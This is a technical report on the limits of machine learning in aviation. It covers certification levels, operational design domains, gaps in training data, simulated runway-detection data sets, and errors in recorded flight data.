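# Technical limits of machine learning in aviation: data quality, rare conditions and sensor error

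## Where is machine learning used in aviation, and what does an aircraft system have to prove?

In machine learning, a computer derives rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Aviation companies use it mostly on the ground, to plan routes, search flight records and predict which parts will fail. Engineers also test it in aircraft, where a model might find the runway in a camera image, spot other traffic or carry out some of a pilot's tasks. The model depends on its training data and the aircraft's sensors. Both can be inadequate, because most recorded flights are uneventful and sensors can ice over, lose their signal or report false values. Regulators accept a safety-critical system only with evidence that its dangerous failures will practically never happen.

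### Training and freezing a model

Many machine learning models in aviation are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network to locate a runway in a camera image, developers collect images of approaches, and people mark the corners of the runway in each one. A training algorithm runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the marked corners, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Avionics News (2023) describes the process as an algorithm that tunes a complicated statistical model on millions of images. Developers then measure the network's accuracy on a test set of images that were not used in training. After that they freeze the model, so the weights no longer change once it is on the aircraft. Hayes and Skogstad (2025),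 in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, a study based on interviews with ten specialists, report that neither Europe nor the United States permits a model to keep learning in flight. New flight data can enter the software only through further development and recertification.

### Ground tools, trials and approved functions

Most machine learning in aviation today is used on the ground. *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes dispatchers using models to compare routes by weather, fuel and traffic, maintenance departments looking for early signs of trouble in data from thousands of onboard sensors, and technicians using image recognition to find damage. Safety departments apply machine learning to incident reports and operational monitoring, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety*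 (2026), the report of a forum in Brussels. Researchers also train neural networks to detect hazards such as volcanic ash in satellite images, for forecasters to assess. These models usually affect the aircraft only through a person or an established procedure. If a maintenance model misses a worn pump, for example, the ordinary inspection schedule still applies.

Some models run on board but are not flight functions. Li, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Edge Intelligence in Civil Aviation*, write that airlines are investing in onboard computers that process aircraft data and run certain models during flight. Knowing that a model runs on an aircraft is therefore little help in judging what would happen if it failed.

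The trials that come closest to flying the aircraft involve vision. The Swiss company Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied ways to certify neural networks. Their two test cases, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, were visual landing guidance and the detection of other aircraft by camera. For collision avoidance, researchers have trained small networks to imitate the very large decision tables of ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft. The networks need far less memory than the tables, but they remain prototypes. The American company Merlin Labs goes further and automates many of a pilot's tasks at once. In 2026 a reporter flew in its Cessna Caravan, which was labelled "experimental", for CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*. The system listened to instructions from a mock air traffic controller, answered by radio and turned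 the aeroplane once the test pilot had authorised the turn.

As of early October 2026, no public announcement shows that a machine-learned function has been approved for a role in which its failure could destroy an airliner. There is also little public evidence of approval for less critical roles. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) stated that commercial aircraft carried no AI components at the time. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) reported that Daedalean expected a certificate for its traffic detection in light aircraft by early 2025, but no confirmation has been found. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) expected the first approvals to be in runway-overrun alerting, which warns a crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway.

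AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reports that EASA approved an overrun alerting system for an Embraer airliner in July 2026. More evidence is needed before this approval can count as the first certified learned function and fulfil that forecast. AIN mentions "predictive algorithms" but does not describe them as learned, and an ordinary formula for stopping distance is also predictive.

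Several other milestones concern a method or a company, and none of them approves a product. Daedalean lists an FAA issue paper and an EASA certification review item from April 2022, which set out how the authorities will treat a novel design, and gives certification of a specific application as the step still to come. At the 2025 Paris Airshow, Bas Gouverneur told the interviewer Alex Scerri that Daedalean had developed a certification method with both authorities. Merlin received a design-organisation certificate in New Zealand in August 2026, according to AirPro News' *Merlin Inc Earns New Zealand Part 146 Design Organization Certificate* (2026). The certificate allows the company to approve designs internally but does not approve the Merlin Pilot system. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the European rules for learned systems were still in draft in September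 2026.

### What the sensors measure

An onboard model gets all its information about the flight from sensors. A forward-facing pitot tube picks up the pressure of the oncoming air, and static ports, small openings flush with the fuselage, pick up the pressure of the surrounding air. The difference between the two pressures, which at low speeds equals half the air density times the speed squared, gives the airspeed. Static pressure alone gives the altitude. An angle-of-attack vane is a small fin that lines up with the local airflow and so indicates the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines how close the aircraft is to a stall. Engineers call airspeed, altitude and angle of attack "air data". An inertial unit contains gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure rotation and acceleration, and a computer adds up these measurements to calculate attitude, speed and position.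 The unit needs no outside signal, but its small errors add up too. A receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, computes position and time from the arrival times of satellite signals. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground from the echo of radio waves it sends downwards, mostly at heights below 2,500 feet (about 760 metres). Software has to infer distance from camera images.

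### Failure classes and assurance levels

How much proof an aircraft system needs depends on what would happen if it failed. The rules for large aeroplanes, section 25.1309 in the United States and CS 25.1309 in Europe, are based on failure conditions. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aeroplane and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the weather. Engineers classify these conditions by severity, and each class has a probability limit and, by convention, a design assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development has to be.

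| Class | Typical effect | Term for the permitted probability | Usual limit per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or much higher crew workload | Remote | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
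| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Probable | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), as a reference value | D |
| No safety effect | None on safety | None | None | E |

*AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on this rule, defines the average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of occurrences over the life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by their total flying hours. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A catastrophic condition exactly at its limit would then have an expected 0.09 occurrences in the life of the whole fleet, and a hazardous one would have nine. These figures agree with the verbal definitions in a summary of the European guidance by the training company Sassofia (2024). Under those definitions, an extremely improbable condition is not expected to occur in the entire life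 of a type, while an extremely remote one may occur a few times across the fleet.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of one in a billion from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. It assumes that about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident and gives each an equal share of the target (10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour). The limit is an engineering convention rather than a measured value, because the 100 is a round assumption. How far testing could show that a trained model meets the limit is a separate and difficult question.

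Catastrophic conditions, the most severe class, must have a low probability and must also not result from a single failure (Sassofia, 2024). The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. Three airspeed probes of the same design therefore offer less protection than three independent probes would if one cause can disable all three.

Design assurance levels exist because software errors differ from broken parts. Engineers can estimate from experience how quickly a pump wears out, but a programming mistake is in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the right input arrives. They therefore do not give it a failure rate and instead control it through the development process. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. The level depends on the use, which Luettig and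 colleagues illustrate with their own network for identifying the lamp on an electrical connection. The function belongs at level D in cabin lighting and at level A in emergency lighting. A wrong lamp colour has no safety effect, but if the network mistakes some other device for a lamp and the system drives current through it, this could cause a fire, which they class as catastrophic. Such demanding uses are rare in the research literature. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and classed only three of the applications in them as hazardous.

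EASA also numbers its AI applications, and these numbers can be confused with the assurance levels. The scale in EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, runs from 0 to 3 and describes how people and machines share the work, from automated information gathering to operation with little or no human intervention. It does not measure how severe a failure would be, so a Level 1 system that advises a pilot can still do great harm if the pilot acts on a wrong answer.

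### Why a trained network breaks the chain from requirement to code

Conventional assurance relies on tracing code to requirements. Engineers write down what an aircraft function must do, break this into requirements for a system and then for its software, and write code for each requirement. Every requirement needs tests, and every piece of code needs a requirement that justifies it. If a reviewer finds code without one, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody intended. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this documentation and verification the foundation of software certification in aviation.

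Developers can require that a neural network find the runway to within a certain error, and they can trace the code that does the arithmetic. But they cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, and its value has no meaning on its own. According to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), a learning algorithm infers the intended behaviour from data, whereas in conventional development engineers specify and program it. The data therefore partly replace the requirements, and a gap in the data is like a missing requirement that reviewers cannot find by reading the code.

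Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter with a triangular rotor pylon shaped rather like a cone. Nobody had written a rule linking triangles with helicopters, so there was no line of code to correct.

Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, is also much less useful for neural networks. For level A software, DO-178C calls for tests that exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome. A neural network mostly repeats the same arithmetic, so a single image can run nearly all of its code. Full coverage is therefore easy to reach but gives little information about how the network will handle the next image.

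Specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees doubted that it makes sense to certify a system in advance if its behaviour is designed to evolve. Another compared a learned model to a light bulb or a screw, a component with known performance characteristics that the aircraft's designer must build around. Freezing the model answers much of the first objection, because the authority then examines one fixed version. The second view is harder to satisfy, because someone must establish the model's performance characteristics, which hold only for the conditions in which they were measured.

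### The operational design domain

Engineers define the conditions in which a system is designed to work as its operational design domain (ODD). For the runway-finding network, the ODD might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, dry paved runways, heights between 1,000 and 100 feet, and a clean lens. Generalisation means that the network keeps its measured performance on new data from the same domain, for instance at a paved runway that was not in its training images. The cone error was a failure to generalise if the detector's domain included airfields, where cones are common. Robustness means that performance stays acceptable when the input is disturbed, faulty or unusual, for example when an insect hits the lens or low sun washes out half the picture.

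A runway under snow lies outside this domain. If the training images contained nothing like it, the picture is also an out-of-distribution input, and the accuracy measured on the test set no longer applies. The network will still output four runway corners, since its basic design includes no way to withhold them. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions of use as a whole differ from the training data. The Flight Safety Foundation warns of it in ground tools, where a model built for one airport may not remain effective at another.

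Defining the operational design domain (ODD) is harder than the runway example suggests. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, points out that EASA requires certain properties of an ODD but gives developers no format or method for defining one. A list of separate ranges, the obvious format, can include combinations outside the flight envelope, the set of speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft can safely fly. For example, an airliner may fly at 150 knots near the ground and at 40,000 feet in cruise, but it would stall at an indicated 150 knots at 40,000 feet. Normal flights supply no data for that combination, and if a blocked probe causes such a reading in cruise, checking each range separately will not catch the error.

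## Why do training data miss so many flight conditions?

Airlines record a great deal of flight data, and the number of records is not the main obstacle to closing the gaps in it. Suppose engineers describe the conditions of a flight with ten parameters, such as altitude, airspeed, temperature and visibility, and divide each into ten ranges. The ranges can combine in 10¹⁰, or ten billion, ways. Each of 1,000 aeroplanes in a fleet might fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 10.8 billion seconds. One record per second would be enough to fill every combination if the records were spread evenly across them.

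In practice, the records are concentrated in a few combinations of flight conditions. An airliner in cruise holds almost the same speed and height for hours, and the next day's flight on the same route repeats most of these conditions. Camera images are repetitive too. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) worked with real images from 27 American airports and found that images of the same airport were much alike because they showed the same runways from nearby points.

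Crews also avoid hazards by flying around thunderstorms and diverting when fog closes an airport, so the recordings contain few examples of the conditions that a safety function most needs to handle. Waiting for such conditions to occur is slow, especially when two must coincide. If one flight hour in 1,000 involved severe icing and one in 100,000 a false airspeed reading, and the two were independent, they would coincide once in 100 million hours, or about once in 33 years for the fleet above. They are not independent, because ice can block the airspeed probes, so the true rate is higher than the product of the two rates.

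Test pilots fly some of the missing conditions on purpose, including natural icing and approaches to the stall, but they build up to each hazard separately and at a safe height. No responsible test programme would combine heavy icing, several failed probes and a night approach close to the stall just to collect training data.

### Impossible combinations

The figure of ten billion is too high, because many flight parameters depend on each other. Air pressure falls with altitude, for example, so no aircraft will encounter sea-level pressure at 40,000 feet. If three of the ten parameters followed exactly from the other seven, only ten million combinations would remain.

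Most dependencies are looser than this. The temperature at a given altitude varies with season and place, and icing needs both cold and moisture, within limits that are hard to define exactly. Engineers therefore replace a very long but simple list of conditions with a smaller set whose limits they have to justify. They may leave out real conditions if they set the limits too narrowly, or spend effort on conditions that never occur if they set them too widely.

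Sensor faults make it even harder to separate possible conditions from impossible ones. Engineers can rule out the aircraft actually flying at 150 knots at 40,000 feet, but a blocked probe can produce that reading, so they can't rule it out as an input to the model.

### How engineers describe the domain

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* sets out a way to describe the operational design domain (ODD) of a learned system. Engineers start with the operating conditions of the whole aircraft and assign part of them to each system, then to the learned component, and finally to the model inside it. The component also includes ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs.

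At each level, engineers list three groups of parameters. Environmental parameters include temperature, wind, ice and the brightness of a camera image. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and angle of attack. System-health parameters define whether the function must still work with worn parts, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. If engineers leave this group out of the domain, they are assuming that everything on the aircraft works. They give each parameter a permitted range and, where it matters, a distribution showing how often its values occur.

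The paper illustrates this with a simplified flight envelope for a model used during take-off. The envelope specifies altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and Mach numbers (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound) from 0 to 0.4. In the example, there are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so engineers restrict the model to altitudes of at least 0 feet, and another part of the system has to handle lower airports. The upper speed limit may also be wrong, because heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to include these aircraft, they would discover the missing requirement only in service.

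The position of a data point relative to these limits determines its category:

| Category | Meaning | Example for the take-off model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
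| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | An erroneous value that falls inside the domain | The outlier above, with its altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside the domain as described, but outside it if the description had included a missing parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in warmer air than the training data contained |

A range check can find an outlier, but not an inlier or a novelty. An inlier comes from a processing error but looks like an ordinary take-off. In the novelty example, the engineers left air temperature out of the description, so the model gives the response that would suit Mach 0.225. A monitor that checks only speed and altitude would not detect the novelty. Engineers could detect it in operation only if they knew which parameter was missing, in which case they could add that parameter to the description.

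Any coverage figure reflects only the listed parameters, so test data can cover every combination of them while an unlisted parameter never changes.

### Counting the covered combinations

EASA asks for test data that cover the whole domain with the necessary completeness, but its guidance does not specify how to demonstrate this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do so in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Engineers first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, where this hides no safety-relevant difference. They then work out which parameters depend on each other and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. Finally, they divide the remaining space into cells, each a combination of parameter ranges, and count how many contain at least one test case.

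Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its domain has five variables: the height difference between the aircraft (100 ranges), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 ranges each), the time until they are closest (60 ranges) and the previous advice (nine possible values). These combine into 55,296,000 cells. The domain was small enough that the researchers didn't need to merge parameters, but they held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 cells.

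They reduced these further with a calculation. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, and the aircraft with the system climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. They define a near collision as a height difference of no more than 100 feet at the closest point. If τ seconds remain, the two aircraft can come that close only if their present height difference is no greater than

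h_max = 100 + 53.3 τ feet,

up to the domain's limit of 1,500 feet. With ten seconds left, for example, aircraft more than 633 feet apart in height cannot come that close. Beyond about 26 seconds the formula excludes nothing. The researchers also removed cells in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, and 76,416 cells remained.

Most of the reduction from 55 million comes from the choice of scope. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice reduced the space by a factor of 288, while the later constraints reduced it by a further factor of only about 2.5. Realistically, the other aircraft may climb or descend, and including those cases would raise the count before the later constraints to more than six million. Stefani and colleagues say their constraints discard no combination that matters for safety. This is doubtful for aircraft that are moving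 apart, because a faulty network could tell a descending aircraft to climb back towards the other one.

The researchers then checked how many cells their existing simulation data covered. The 1.97 million rows occupied only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36 percent, an average of about 300 rows per occupied cell. Of the 76,416 cells that remained after the constraints, the data covered 2,001, or 2.62 percent. The method therefore discards more than two-thirds of the occupied cells. The low figures are unsurprising because the researchers had not designed these simulations for coverage, but they show that a dataset can have many rows and still cover few cells.

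The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can use to create new simulations. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that even full coverage would have limited meaning, because one test case is enough to count a cell as covered, whether or not the system gave the right advice.

### Deriving the domain from data

Experts may not know all the dependencies in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore start with the data and infer the domain from them. Their method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ around each recorded state. Its value is 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions are wide where the records lie close together and narrow around isolated records. For any new state x, the method combines them into a single score:

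α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

If two nearby records each contribute 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A state counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers used held-out records to set the threshold so that it should wrongly exclude at most about 10 percent of further states of the same kind. If they know that certain states lie outside the domain, the algorithm narrows the nearby functions until the score at each of those states is low enough.

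Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental collision-avoidance systems, using 622,110 states from earlier experiments for the vertical-manoeuvre system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They already knew each system's true domain, so they could check the results. More than 99 percent of the states that the method accepted belonged to the domain, but it accepted only 59 percent of the test states in the vertical system's domain and 46 percent of those in the horizontal system's domain.

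These results are compatible with the 10 percent target, because the target applies to states drawn from the same source as the records. Half of the test states were instead spread evenly over the full parameter ranges, and the records contained no data from large parts of the domain. The method rejected many valid states because nothing similar had been recorded.

When the researchers deliberately left a region out of the vertical system's data, their cautious method wrongly accepted 4.2 percent of the points in it. A convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents or holes that encloses all the records, accepted 54.7 percent. But their method cannot tell whether a condition is safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that the derived domain includes any dangerous conditions in the data and excludes valid conditions missing from them. If crews avoid icing, a domain derived from their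 flights may exclude icing, even though the aircraft could still encounter it.

### What MLEAP found

The two DLR studies deal with a few numerical variables. But a camera image has millions of pixel values, and no obvious list of parameters describes everything in it. MLEAP, an EU-funded research project for EASA, looked for methods that could assess images and speech recordings as well as tables. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out between 2022 and 2024.

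The project examined the completeness of data sets, meaning how fully they cover the domain, and their representativeness, meaning how closely they resemble what the system will meet in operation. These two properties can conflict. If one approach in 1,000 is to a snow-covered runway, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten with snow, probably too few to learn from. Adding thousands of snowy images helps the model learn but makes the set less representative. EASA (2024), in slides from a conference on the project, called this balance delicate and noted a lack of tools designed to assess either property.

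The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identified more than 15 factors that influence how complete and representative a data set is. It drew on more than 80 references and tested the most promising methods, first on small public data sets and then on aviation tasks. No method could isolate even some of the factors. The consortium described the methods' output as "fuzzy" and concluded that experts must interpret it. The experiments on speech data were not helpful.

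The MLEAP Consortium still considered the results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods. It recommends using the ODD to specify what data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing. EASA has not adopted the consortium's conclusions as its position. These conclusions mean that a developer can argue that a data set is sufficient but has no accepted measurement to prove it.

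### Runway images

In camera-based runway detection, for example, companies have flown cameras on real approaches but rarely publish the images. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) therefore built a public data set, *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection), mostly from Google Earth views rendered as if from the nose of a landing aircraft.

Ducoffe and colleagues first defined the conditions their images would cover. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway, within four degrees of the centreline, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. It is clear daylight, without clouds or rain, and nothing hides the runway. The training set contains 14,433 images of 32 runways, all of them synthetic. They chose about 450 images per runway as a compromise, because they expected thousands to be so similar that a model might learn those particular pictures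 and do badly on others, while a few dozen might miss unusual positions.

Of the 2,315 images in the test set, 2,221 are synthetic and 94 are real. Those 94 make up less than 1 percent of all the images in the data set. Ducoffe and colleagues took the real images from videos of landings and marked the runways by hand. Chigot and colleagues report 1,800 real images in LARD, perhaps because they counted a later release.

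*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to about 110,000 images of 260 major airports. The first version covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 percent of commercial traffic. The new images come from two flight simulators and three virtual globes, which display satellite pictures on a model of the Earth. All are synthetic and show ideal weather, partly because some of the sources cannot produce night or bad weather.

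The researchers used this collection to test runway detection at the edge of the domain. A network trained only on runways inside the domain found 57 percent of those just outside it. A second network, trained on both kinds, found 95 percent. Training data that extend slightly beyond the domain can help with edge cases, although the second network also reported more runways that it was supposed to ignore.

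They also trained networks on each image source and tested them on the others. The network trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the rest. A network trained on all five sources had the best average result. Because all five sources consist of artificial images, these tests do not measure a network's accuracy on photographs.

Chigot and colleagues did test their runway detectors on photographs. They trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and others on 10,000 simulated X-Plane images from 199 airports, with or without the real images. Half of the simulated images in the comparison below showed runways at night. They tested the detectors on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, and are higher when a detector finds more runways,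 places its boxes more accurately and raises fewer false detections.

| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Real and simulated, mixed | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Real and simulated, with an added step that aligns the two | 67.50 | 43.75 |

The detector trained on real daytime images scored about three-quarters lower at night than by day. The runways had the same shape, but lights outlined them, and their colours and textures looked different. The detectors trained on simulated night images did far better at night, although they still scored much lower than they did by day.

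It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the night images, because the simulated set also had ten times as many images and airports. Chigot and colleagues do not report how a detector trained only on simulated daytime images performed at night, which would have separated the effects. The test also covered only eight airports.

The night result shows that a condition missing from the training data can cause a severe loss, but neither Chigot and colleagues nor Bougacha and colleagues measured the loss in fog, rain or snow.

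### The case for simulated data, and its limits

Simulation can supply data on conditions that are rare, expensive or too dangerous to fly in. A developer can place the aircraft at any point on the approach and repeat the same view at dusk, in fog or over snow. The runway's position in the simulator is already known, so nobody has to mark its corners by hand. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours on standard computers to generate the images from each source, and a few minutes to label them. Developers of volcanic-ash detectors use simulated data for similar reasons.

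The results on real daytime images support this case. A detector trained only on simulated daytime images scored 59.04, slightly more than the 58.60 scored by one trained on real images. Chigot and colleagues suggest that the network's earlier training on a general collection of photographs may explain this. Adding real images to the simulated ones raised the score to 65.25, so real images were still useful.

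This result is hard to reconcile with LARD 2.0, in which X-Plane was the weakest source for training. The two groups used different networks and images, which may explain the difference. Satellite views may also be a poor substitute for photographs, so a network that fails on Google Earth images could still work with a real camera. In either case, a test between simulators is weak evidence about performance in the air.

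The main objection to simulated data is that a simulator reproduces only the effects its developers modeled. If they left out the glare of approach lights on a wet runway, generating more images will not add it. A test set from the same simulator will also lack the glare, so measured accuracy can be high even though the network has never been trained or tested on it. The glare is then a novelty in the sense described above, because it depends on a parameter that nobody listed.

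Quality control can narrow the data further. Bougacha and colleagues started with the 300 busiest airports and removed 40 whose satellite images were too poor. They also discarded images with missing or badly degraded runway markings, since these defects usually came from the virtual globe. The filtering was necessary for accurate labels, but it also favours runways with clear markings, even though the paint on real runways wears off.

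Developers can check a simulator by comparing its images with real ones taken in the same conditions. This works well for clear days, when real images are plentiful, but they have few or none for severe icing or dense fog, so the check is weakest where they most need the simulator. A small set of real test images can still be useful if it covers the right conditions. Chigot and colleagues needed only 200 night photographs to find a performance loss that a daytime test of any size would have missed.

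## What is wrong with the flight data that do exist?

Recordings can also mislead a model about conditions they do cover, because the values may be wrong, incomplete or badly labelled. *Data-Driven Safety*, a 2021 article by the NASA researchers Oza and Stephens, reports that a modern airliner records nearly one gigabyte of raw data per flight. Airlines get most of the flight data they analyse from the quick access recorder, a unit that stores thousands of measurements for routine use and is separate from the accident recorder. Each measurement passes through several devices and programs before reaching a training set, and any of them can distort it.

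### From sensor to training set

Most airliners supply the cabin with compressed air from their engines, and valves in this bleed air system regulate the pressure. A sensor converts the pressure into an electrical signal, a cable carries the signal to an acquisition card and a converter, and a recorder stores the resulting number. Each of these parts can fail briefly or permanently and leave a fault in the signal, as *Helicopter Data Science* (Mechouche, 2021) points out for a similar chain in helicopters. After the flight, software decodes the file and combines it with data from other systems, and analysts then select, filter and label the result.

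A calibration error shifts every reading. If a sensor reads 2 psi too high for a year, a model can learn the offset as a property of that aircraft. When mechanics replace the sensor, the model may flag the sudden return to correct values as a fault.

Mismatched clocks cause errors when analysts combine records from different systems. Suppose an airliner gains four knots every second on its take-off run, and the clocks of two airspeed channels are half a second apart. The channels' readings will appear to differ by two knots even though both are accurate.

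Units and software can also change during an aircraft's life. If a new file format uses pounds, a fuel flow of 1,000 kilograms per hour is recorded as about 2,205, and a reviewer would probably notice. A revised control program that opens a valve slightly later is harder to spot, because the readings change even though the valve is still healthy.

A low sampling rate can remove an event altogether. Suppose an airspeed reading of 250 knots drops to 90 for one second, from 10.3 to 11.3 seconds into a recording. The stored values depend on the recorder's settings:

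| Recorder setting | Stored values around the drop |
|---|---|
| One reading every 0.25 seconds | Four readings of 90 |
| One reading every second | 250, 90, 250 |
| One reading every 4 seconds, at 8 and 12 seconds | 250, 250 |
| One average over every 4 seconds | 250, 210, 250 |

If an event lasts d seconds and the recorder takes a reading every T seconds, with d shorter than T, the chance of catching an event that starts at a random moment is d/T. A recorder that takes a reading every four seconds would miss, on average, three out of four one-second drops.

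At one reading per second, the drop appears as a single odd value, which an analyst may take for noise. A median filter, which replaces each value with the median of that value and its two neighbours, would turn the 90 back into 250. Longer events are much easier to preserve. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) uses data from airliner approaches, recorded about once per second. Late flap deployments in these data last about 160 seconds, so each one fills about 160 readings.

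### Missing values and defective signals

Some quantities are never recorded. *A Constant-Gain Equation-Error Framework for Airliner Aerodynamic Monitoring Using QAR Data* (2025) notes that airline recordings often lack parameters that engineers need for standard estimates of an aircraft's aerodynamics. On one Airbus helicopter type, only the prototypes measure the power going to the tail rotor. Mechouche used a virtual sensor, a model that estimates this power from other measurements. The model was trained on about 50 hours of test flights and accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the measured power. Airbus then applied it to more than 100,000 flight hours of customer data. Customers' helicopters have no sensor to check the estimates against, and Mechouche warns that their locations, pilots and missions differ from those of the test flights.

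Other values go missing for only a few seconds. A common remedy is linear interpolation, which draws a straight line across the gap. If the last reading before the gap is a at time t₁ and the next is b at time t₂, the filled value at time t is

x(t) = a + (b − a)(t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁).

An interpolated value always lies between the readings before and after the gap. Suppose a sticking valve drives the bleed pressure from 40 psi up to 60 and back to 42 while the signal is lost. The filled record rises smoothly from 40 to 42 and does not show the surge.

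The gap itself may have been a symptom of a fault, such as a connector that loses contact when the engine vibrates. Interpolation removes that sign too, unless developers mark every filled value so that the model can distinguish it from a measurement.

Deleting incomplete flights also has drawbacks. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed flights with missing variables or corrupted sensor streams from *Pneuma*, a public data set on bleed air systems. A model trained on the remaining flights gets no examples of such inputs, and some of the deleted flights may have contained the faults it is meant to detect.

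Learned models can help find defective recordings before anyone uses them. Mechouche trained a classifier on 390 helicopter vibration signals that a vibration expert had sorted into six categories: normal signals, bearing faults, cabling problems, saturation (the signal exceeds the measurable range), sudden steps, and signals whose statistical properties change over time. The classifier used summary numbers rather than the full signals. One was the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, which a few large spikes are enough to raise. The classifier combined the votes of five standard algorithms to choose a category.

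Mechouche used 60 percent of the signals for training and tested the classifier on the other 156. Depending on the category, its precision, the share of signals assigned to a category that belonged there, ranged from 85 to 100 percent, and its probability of detection from 75 to 100 percent. Mechouche calls these results preliminary because they come from a single split of the data, and recommends repeating the test with other splits. The categories averaged only 26 test signals each, so misclassifying one more signal in a category of that size would lower its probability of detection by about four percentage points.

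### What the labels mean

Airlines mostly look for safety problems with exceedances, which are rules that flag a flight when a few variables cross a limit, for example when the plane is too fast at 1,000 feet on approach. If developers use these flags as labels, a model learns to find what the airline had already chosen to look for. Oza and Stephens write that exceedances are effective for known problems but are not designed to find unknown ones. A limit that suited operations when the airline set it may also no longer suit them.

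Identical flight data can get different labels. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Flight Safety Event Prediction*, Harms (2020) studied unstable approaches at one airline. The airline's rules required an aircraft to have the right speed, descent rate, thrust and configuration by 500 feet in good visibility, and by 1,000 feet in cloud or poor visibility. An approach that first meets these requirements at 700 feet therefore counts as stable on a clear day and unstable in cloud. An error in the weather report can reverse the label, and other airlines may set different limits.

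Labels for mechanical faults usually come from maintenance records, which give the date when mechanics found or repaired a fault, but the fault may have begun many flights earlier. Lin and colleagues use a rule drawn from maintenance practice to label the 100 flights before each documented fault as warning flights. They count flights as normal only if they are more than 500 flights before any fault and more than 50 after one, and they exclude flights that fit neither label.

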